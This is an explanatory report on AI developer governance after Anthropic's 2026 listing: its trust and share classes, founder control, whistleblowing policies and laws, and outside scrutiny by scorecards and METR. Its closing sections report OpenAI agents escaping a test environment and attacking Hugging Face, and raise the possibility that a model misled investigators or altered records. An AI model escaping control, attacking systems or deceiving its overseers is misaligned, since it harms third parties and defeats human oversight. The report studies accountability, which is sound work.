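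The first trustees were Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who ran global health charities; Zach Robinson, who ran an effective altruism charity; and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job.

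Shah now chairs the Trust, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Richard Fontaine, who runs a Washington national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* gives the number of trustees as five, but that may be the intended number rather than the current one. One count made after Bernanke's appointment lists only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, and omits Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who joined early in 2026.

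As of early October 2026, the Trust had chosen three of Anthropic's sitting directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). They were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis. A fourth, the software executive Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trustees hadn't replaced him. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

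Anthropic must warn the trustees before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or allowing a majority of its shares to change hands. loops assumes that the warning gives the Trust time to use its directors to stop such a step. The trustees normally see the Risk Report only after Anthropic's executives have decided on a model, so they may get more notice of a sale of the company than of a dangerous launch.

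Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque. When loops wrote, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that the Trust had apparently joined and that might restrict whom it can put on the board. Bilanz adds that the Trust can stop company decisions. This power is mainly indirect, since the trustees work through the directors they elect. The clearest exception is the Trust's own vote on a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

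### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, before the filing became public, that the company planned to give them extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholders. Founder control is a recent addition to a structure that had relied on the Trust to protect the company's mission.

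Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public filing of 26 October that contains its draft prospectus, sets out five classes of common stock. The company sold only Class A to the public. The founders hold Class F through their own company, Founder LLC.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
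| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Class N shares usually become Class A when a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic but have almost no say in how the company is run while their stakes remain in Class N. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

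Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had expected a price of $70 to $78 but settled on $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That figure includes employees' options and unvested shares; without them, the value was about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic and existing holders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO. About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

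Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion. In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Moran (2026) notes that the banks handling the sale had an option to buy up to 147 million more Class A shares. Using it would raise another $12.2 billion without reducing the founders' share of the vote.

### Counting the votes

#### If every Class A holder opposed the founders

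The founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Financial Express reports that each founder keeps about 240 million Class A shares, or 3.2% of the class, which implies a total of about 7.5 billion. The single Class F share would then have about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain enough votes to keep the founders at 50.1%.

The real margin would be wider, because the founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven voted the same way, they would have about 61%, and all other Class A holders together would have about 39%. The public buyers paid $81.3 billion for roughly 13% of Class A, which gives them about 6.5% of the votes on general matters.

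Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of them can normally direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. To do so, Dario Amodei needs three allies, and his sister could be one of them. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that some decisions require a larger majority.

The founders can also lose their influence as a block if they disagree. When no majority forms, Founder LLC generally has to divide its vote in the same proportions as the Class A holders, which leaves the decision to those shareholders. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three over a director. If 60% of the Class A votes go against that director, 60% of the Class F vote does too, and the director loses.

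#### Who could dismiss Dario Amodei

The board has seven seats. The Trust fills four, and the founders can choose who fills the other three because they control the general vote. Razavi's seat used to belong to the preferred investors, so outside investors no longer have a seat they can fill without the founders' consent.

With all seven seats filled, four directors can dismiss the chief executive, so the Trust's four directors could do it even if the other three objected. The trustees can't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit notes, but they can replace any of their directors who refuse to act. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three trustees on a full Trust could begin the process. The founders can't vote those directors out, but they could keep Amodei on the board after he lost his job, since he holds one of the seats they control.

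With Kreps's seat vacant, the Trust and the shareholders each had three directors in early October. Under the charter then in force, Amodei could break a tie on the board unless he had a conflict of interest, so on most questions he and the other two shareholder directors could defeat the Trust's three. He would presumably have had a conflict over his own dismissal, but a tied motion fails, so he would have stayed. By leaving the seat empty for about five months as the company prepared to list, the trustees gave up the majority on which their power depends, though they could restore it at any time with one appointment.

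The division of votes also affects a sale of the company. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs approval from the board and then the shareholders. The Trust's directors could block a merger at the board stage, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote.

#### Overruling the Trust

The founders' 50.1% gives them no power over the Trust's seats without help from employees. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, with employees voting through Class E. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity, so a wealthy early employee who has pledged a great deal will have far more say than a recent recruit who has pledged nothing.

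Anthropic has always allowed some way to bypass the trustees. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the Trust's consent. The charter in force in early October also had a procedure for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, but loops notes that this required the Trust's agreement and large majorities of several shareholder classes.

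The strength of the Trust depends on how many employee votes it takes to override it. Even a high threshold might not be enough to protect it. In November 2023, about 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return, so a rule requiring the support of nine in ten employees would not have saved the directors who had dismissed him.

Weighting votes by charitable pledges may help a little. Employees who plan to give their shares away lose less personally if a delayed launch lowers the share price, so they might side with trustees who want the delay. But many of them presumably joined because they trusted the founders. If the trustees dismissed a popular chief executive for reasons they couldn't make public, these employees might be among the first to object.

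#### When the founders leave

If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The whole process, including the first 90 days, takes about 18 months.

The countdown starts only after five of the seven founders have left. If three stay, any two of them can normally direct 50.1% of the vote. If the Amodeis are among the three, they could outvote the third founder and all other shareholders combined on general matters.

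Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will decide general matters and elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Reuters reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so shareholders won't be able to replace all their directors at one meeting. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it protects directors from shareholders. The Trust should be most powerful after most of the founders have left, because it will keep its majority and employees will no longer have the Class E votes that could help to overrule it.

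The Class T share could also disappear. Anthropic's directors would then still have to follow the company's rules on public benefit, but no separate body could remove them if they didn't.

### Protection from market pressure

Suppose Anthropic held back a finished model for six months because of a bad test result, and its shares fell by 40%. In a company with one vote per share, a hedge fund could buy a stake, put up its own candidates for the board and promise to release the model. A rival could also offer to buy the whole company. At Anthropic, the fund would lose even if every Class A holder outside the founders' group supported it. A bidder who bought every Class A share, including the founders', would have 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's four seats. Anthropic warns in its filing that its structure could discourage unwanted takeovers and attempts to remove directors,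 according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The structure is meant to have this effect, though investors may dislike it.

Founder control at Anthropic also spreads power more widely than at many technology companies. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, with Anthropic, where seven founders share it. The seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have all stayed at the company they founded. A chief executive who wanted to abandon a safety commitment for money would have to persuade at least three of them in any Founder LLC vote. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He can make that promise more credibly than an executive whom shareholders could replace.

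thezvi expects founder control to last well beyond the point at which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. If so, the rules for the founders' departure will matter less than how the founders behave in the next few years.

### Who checks the founders

This structure frees the founders from shareholder control, but they are also large shareholders themselves. At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion, including options and unvested shares. Each also sold about $280 million of stock in the offering. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their financial motive but still leaves each with billions of dollars at stake.

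The founders' control doesn't depend on their stake, so it won't shrink as they sell shares. A founder who has sold most of his shares has less to gain from a reckless launch, but also less to lose if the company goes wrong under his leadership.

The founders also have some influence over the choice of directors. Because the Trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual requirements, including having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on that committee. A structure designed to keep the Trust independent of management therefore gave a senior manager a formal role in finding directors, although the trustees still decide who fills their own seats.

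Special votes also don't reduce pressure from lenders, suppliers and customers. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and the buildings and equipment needed for it. It owes about $70 billion of this within a year, slightly more than its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which Anthropic might miss if it delayed a major model.

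The founders can outvote a fund manager who objects, but the company must still pay these bills. Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received the money from its listing. It could therefore afford a delay of several months, but perhaps not a pause of several years, whoever controlled the board.

#### Whether the trustees know enough

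thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership supports him. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the first trustees. None of the three on the latest count has a comparable background, and none of the four people the trustees are known to have put on the board made a career in AI safety.

A lack of technical knowledge matters more for some decisions than for others. A trustee doesn't need to understand machine learning to notice that a chief executive has misled the board, and Bernanke has more experience of institutions under extreme stress than almost any AI researcher. Fontaine knows how governments might try to use or seize a powerful model. But the Trust can also order an outside review of a Risk Report, and it can only use that power well if somebody on the Trust can recognise that a test was too weak or that an argument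 rests on a doubtful assumption. If nobody can, the trustees will rely on explanations from Anthropic's staff.

The trustees could reserve two of their five seats for AI safety researchers. Suitable people are hard to find because most experts work for a developer, receive money from one or advise a government that regulates developers. The trustees could instead hire technical advisers who answer only to the Trust. These advisers would also help the trustees decide when to order a review.

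### Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Founders control three of Anthropic's main competitors, but none of these companies has a body like the Trust. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' control comes from shares with ten votes each. If a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares, and those 13 carry ten votes each while the other 87 carry one, the founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%. Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is very similar.

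| Company | Who controls the general vote | Chief executive | Who could dismiss the chief executive against the controllers' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | Dario Amodei, a co-founder | The four directors whom the Trust elects |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | The board, until he replaced it |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Musk | The board, until he replaced it |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Sundar Pichai | The board, until they replaced it |

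Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, can outvote the company's other shareholders. In 2019, about two-thirds of the votes from outside investors supported replacing him as chair of the board with an independent person, but the proposal failed because he opposed it. This kind of control lets founders protect the public at shareholders' expense, but it also lets them ignore shareholders who ask them to protect the public. Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety for years and later reached a settlement over the issue, which is a reason to doubt that freedom from investors makes a company more careful.

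Musk both leads and controls SpaceX. Its AI business, xAI, began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status, and the formal mission that came with it, in 2024. The change became widely known only a year later. Anthropic's founders could not drop its public purpose as quietly, because the trustees and their directors could object.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept just over half of the shareholder votes. Together they could replace the board if it refused to dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google DeepMind's leaders could therefore appeal to Page and Brin if they disagreed with Pichai, but the two founders have no formal duty to put safety ahead of profit.

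*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the New York Times as another precedent. The family that controls the newspaper holds a class of shares that elects about 70% of its directors, which helps protect its journalism from investors. The Trust works similarly, but its trustees don't inherit their positions or own part of the business.

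DeepMind's founders wanted a similar arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google refused, and because it already owned all of DeepMind, the founders had no votes to force the change.

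## Letting employees object

A developer's directors and trustees may never hear of a broken safety promise if managers would rather not discuss it. Employees who ran the tests, or who know that nobody ran them, could report it. Whether they do depends on who would receive the report and what they might lose by making it.

### From a quiet word to resignation

Most objections go first to a manager, who knows the work and may be able to fix the problem the same day. This fails if the manager made the decision or has a launch date to meet. An anonymous internal report bypasses the manager, but in a team of six the details may reveal who wrote it, and a report without details is hard to investigate. Board members can overrule the chief executive, but they may know too little about the model to judge a complaint, and will probably ask the chief executive to explain it.

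A regulator can demand documents and seek penalties, but usually only if the company may have broken a law. An employee can speak publicly without showing that a law may have been broken, but risks being fired, and being sued if the statement reveals confidential information. Resigning makes a warning more believable because the employee has given something up, but it also ends their access to the evidence and any say in the next decision.

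Since employees tend to try internal channels first, those channels need to work. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, says many insiders don't know about or understand the channels they have.

### Reporting a breach of the safety framework

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), employees can take a safety concern to the Compliance team directly or through an anonymous hotline. Compliance discusses the concern with subject experts. It may then conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC. OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation. Compliance checks that the right people have enough information to decide, but it doesn't check whether their decision is correct.

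Reports of misconduct get a fuller review, in which an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and determines whether anyone broke a rule. The reporter normally gets an update within 30 days. A breach of the Preparedness Framework could fall under either process, because OpenAI lists non-compliance with the framework as a safety concern but treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers that colleagues skipped a required test may not know whether they did so intentionally, and without evidence of intent the report may get only the lighter review.

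Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier version of OpenAI's policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Sending safety concerns to Compliance reduces that conflict, although Compliance also works for management. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive policy among frontier developers.

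Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other violations under policies it had not published. Employees can report anonymously through a platform run by an outside company, and by default the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's March 2026 update added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

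Because the officer also approves releases, a report that a release broke the rules is partly a complaint about the officer. In its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised a way to send reports about the officer's conduct to one or more directors. That should cover the most serious cases, provided whoever handles the report recognises that the officer is involved.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
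| Concerns covered | Safety risks and misconduct | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives a report | Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer, by default |
| Who looks into it | Compliance and subject experts, or an investigator for misconduct | Anthropic, whose 2024 policy didn't require an independent investigator |
| Whether the board sees it | If Compliance escalates it | Under the 2024 policy, substantial cases and reports about the officer |
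| What protects the reporter | Anonymity and a ban on retaliation | Anonymity, a ban on retaliation and a 2024 promise not to use exit agreements to stop safety criticism |

*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the French developer Mistral as companies that had not. Anthropic has since published the policy described above. The other three may have good private policies, but people considering a job there can't check them.

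### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

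Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within days the company dropped the clause and said it would release former employees from their promises. One of them, Jacob Hilton, credited OpenAI for the change but warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports.

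That June, Hilton and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked for anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and for companies not to punish people who went public (Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*). In July a group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets. They said OpenAI's agreements could penalise employees for talking to federal regulators and made employees give up rewards that federal law offers whistleblowers (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing the Washington Post). OpenAI denied that its policy had ever barred such reports, and published the policy that October.

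The current version lets employees go to Congress, a regulator or California's attorney general without telling OpenAI first, but still treats leaks to the media as misconduct. The 2024 letter's signatories have therefore won much of what they wanted on anonymous reports and regulators, but little on public speech.

A ban on retaliation is also hard to enforce. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees will notice.

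### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. The law also lets courts block a punishment while a case continues and award legal fees to employees who win.

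However, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies, but a researcher who trains models probably doesn't. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections while amending the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Many serious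 harms fall outside this definition.

A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53's other rules, one of which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The employee can therefore report a broken promise even if nobody is likely to die. This second ground avoids much of the problem that Sayidali and colleagues raise, which is that SB 53 protects safety warnings only above the catastrophic threshold. Its usefulness depends on how firm the promises are. For example, an employee who saw OpenAI's management release a model without consulting the Safety Advisory Group would have no breach to report.

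SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public. California's general whistleblower law protects employees SB 53 doesn't cover if they report a violation of SB 53, but not if they warn of a danger that involves no legal violation.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This gives the board a right to see reports that OpenAI's policy lets Compliance decide whether to share. Under the California memorandum, the reports should also reach Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair. A director who has read a warning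 and ignored it will find it harder to deny bad faith in court. Anthropic's trustees aren't directors, so SB 53 gives them no right to the reports.

The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual anonymised summary of the reports his office has reviewed, which may give the first indication of how often employees make such reports.

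### Federal proposals

Most US federal whistleblower protections for private-sector employees cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a warning about AI may fit none of them. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law.

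Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen it and warned a government body might have had no clear protection. Grassley's standard could have covered that warning, but a break-in at one company would probably not have met SB 53's catastrophic threshold.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to get his own bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

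The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House released in June, also contained whistleblower protections (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*). They later split it up and put its rules for the most powerful models in the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's SB 53 (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode all of it without adding strong whistleblower protections, some employees would have less protection than they do now. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress begins with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

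### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wrote that developers might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown, not start one immediately.

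Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did four other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. An employee took little risk by signing something the chief executive had signed. The letter asked nothing of the signatories' own employers, and it suited Anthropic, which already argued that pacing would work only if competitors joined in. The more than 1,100 signatures therefore show how widespread the worry is, but not whether employees can safely accuse their own company of breaking a promise.

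The signatories also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another developer, wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

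The letter's clearest effect was on what companies would say publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea of being able to pace development, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Altman said on the same day that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models had escaped from a test environment, which may have influenced him more than the letter did. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised in its response to slow its own work.

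### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so SB 53's special protections probably didn't cover him. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. On X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

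Coxon considered Anthropic's safety efforts genuine, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Wall Street Journal article. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Agreement from someone in Hubinger's position makes Coxon's warning harder to dismiss as the view of one unhappy employee.

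The resignation drew a lot of attention, but neither company announced that it had changed a model, a release or a policy because of it. Amodei published his essay on pacing the industry four days later, but he had already signed the July letter, and the timing alone is not enough to conclude that Coxon prompted him. Coxon accepted that his departure wouldn't slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

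Kokotajlo's refusal to sign in 2024 reached far fewer people than Coxon's objection but changed more. It drew attention to one contract clause, which journalists could check and OpenAI could delete. Coxon objected to the whole race, which no single company can end by changing a document.

### Reasons to stay quiet

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares that vest over several years, so employees who leave usually forfeit any unvested shares. OpenAI's 2024 reform protected shares that people had already earned, but not those they still expected to receive. Most of its staff also work under contracts that let the company dismiss them without giving a reason. In a private company, even vested shares can be hard to sell without management's help. Anthropic's listing should reduce that dependence, since its employees will be able to sell on the stock market once any restrictions expire.

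Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals do the same, and an employee can't easily tell which details are safe to publish. Employees who give only a general warning protect the public and themselves, but the warning is easy for the company to dismiss because outsiders can't check it.

Some employees also worry about helping a rival. A researcher who thinks their own company is the most careful may fear that a scandal would drive its customers and staff to a less careful one. Resigning could also make the company less safe if someone less worried takes the job. This reasoning resembles Anthropic's argument against pausing alone and has the same weakness, since employees at several companies can each believe theirs is the most careful. A confidential report to California's attorney general partly avoids this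 problem because it can start an investigation without publicity that helps competitors.

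## Letting outsiders examine the company

Employees who report a broken promise risk their jobs, and the public often can't check what they say. Outside examiners don't work for the developer and can publish evidence. But most need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, so the developer has a say in what they examine and publish.

The shallowest kind of examination is a scorecard, which anyone can compile from public documents. Deeper kinds are tests of a finished model, one-off investigations, assessments by assessors embedded in the company, and formal audits against a fixed standard.

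### Scorecards

The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. Its staff gather evidence on about three dozen indicators from published documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, and the institute averages the grades. For governance and accountability, the experts consider the company's legal structure and mission, its whistleblowing policy, and how it has treated employees who spoke up.

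In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta each got a D.

One indicator in the July 2025 edition shows the weakness of grading companies on their documents. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded which developers had run controlled trials of how much a model helps people plan to acquire biological weapons. It credited only Anthropic, based on two pages of a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. It entered "None" for the other six companies. A developer that had run such a trial but kept it private would have received the same entry as one that had run none.

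The questionnaire has a similar problem. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was asked about outside testing before release and named two government institutes and three private groups that had tested its o3 model. Readers can't tell from those names how little time some of the testers reportedly had.

Scorecards are useful for comparing what companies have promised, and a bad grade may embarrass a company into publishing more. But a company can raise its grade by writing a better policy without changing how its leaders behave. For example, a scorecard can show that OpenAI has a committee with the power to halt a release, but not whether the committee has ever done so against management's wishes.

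### Testing the model and checking the argument

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined its ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Such tests can show that a developer has missed or played down a dangerous ability. They reveal much less about the decision to release the model, because the testers usually don't learn who read their results or what those people did next. A test timed to a launch also misses models that the company uses only internally.

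Governments can lose access too. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The institute could not require Anthropic to allow the test. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests.

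Some assessments cover a whole company instead of one model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when models launch. But the developers decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

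Outsiders can also review a company's argument that its models are safe enough. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought readers could learn little about the overall risk from the survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

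Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, so METR was in effect questioning their judgement. METR had seen some of the private evidence behind the report through other work with Anthropic, but it acknowledges in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it didn't examine whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

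### Six days inside OpenAI

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the models had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR, came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the terms of the work in unusual detail.

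The team expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, each recording one AI agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. When the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team also read messages the agents had exchanged and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask the company for data.

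METR, Redwood and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, and what they did and why. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the models were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

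None of the seven questions concerned managers' decisions. METR records that OpenAI paused some tests in early July after agents misused an internal system, then approved a restart on 7 July. The attack arose from the restarted tests. The report doesn't name who approved the restart or explain what they knew, which a director would most want to know.

The researchers acknowledged several limits to their review. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI agents to analyse it and often had to defer to them. The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. These agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of what the agents under review did on their main message board. The researchers found no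 sign that agents had successfully altered the records afterwards, but couldn't exclude it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report included more than 100 verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

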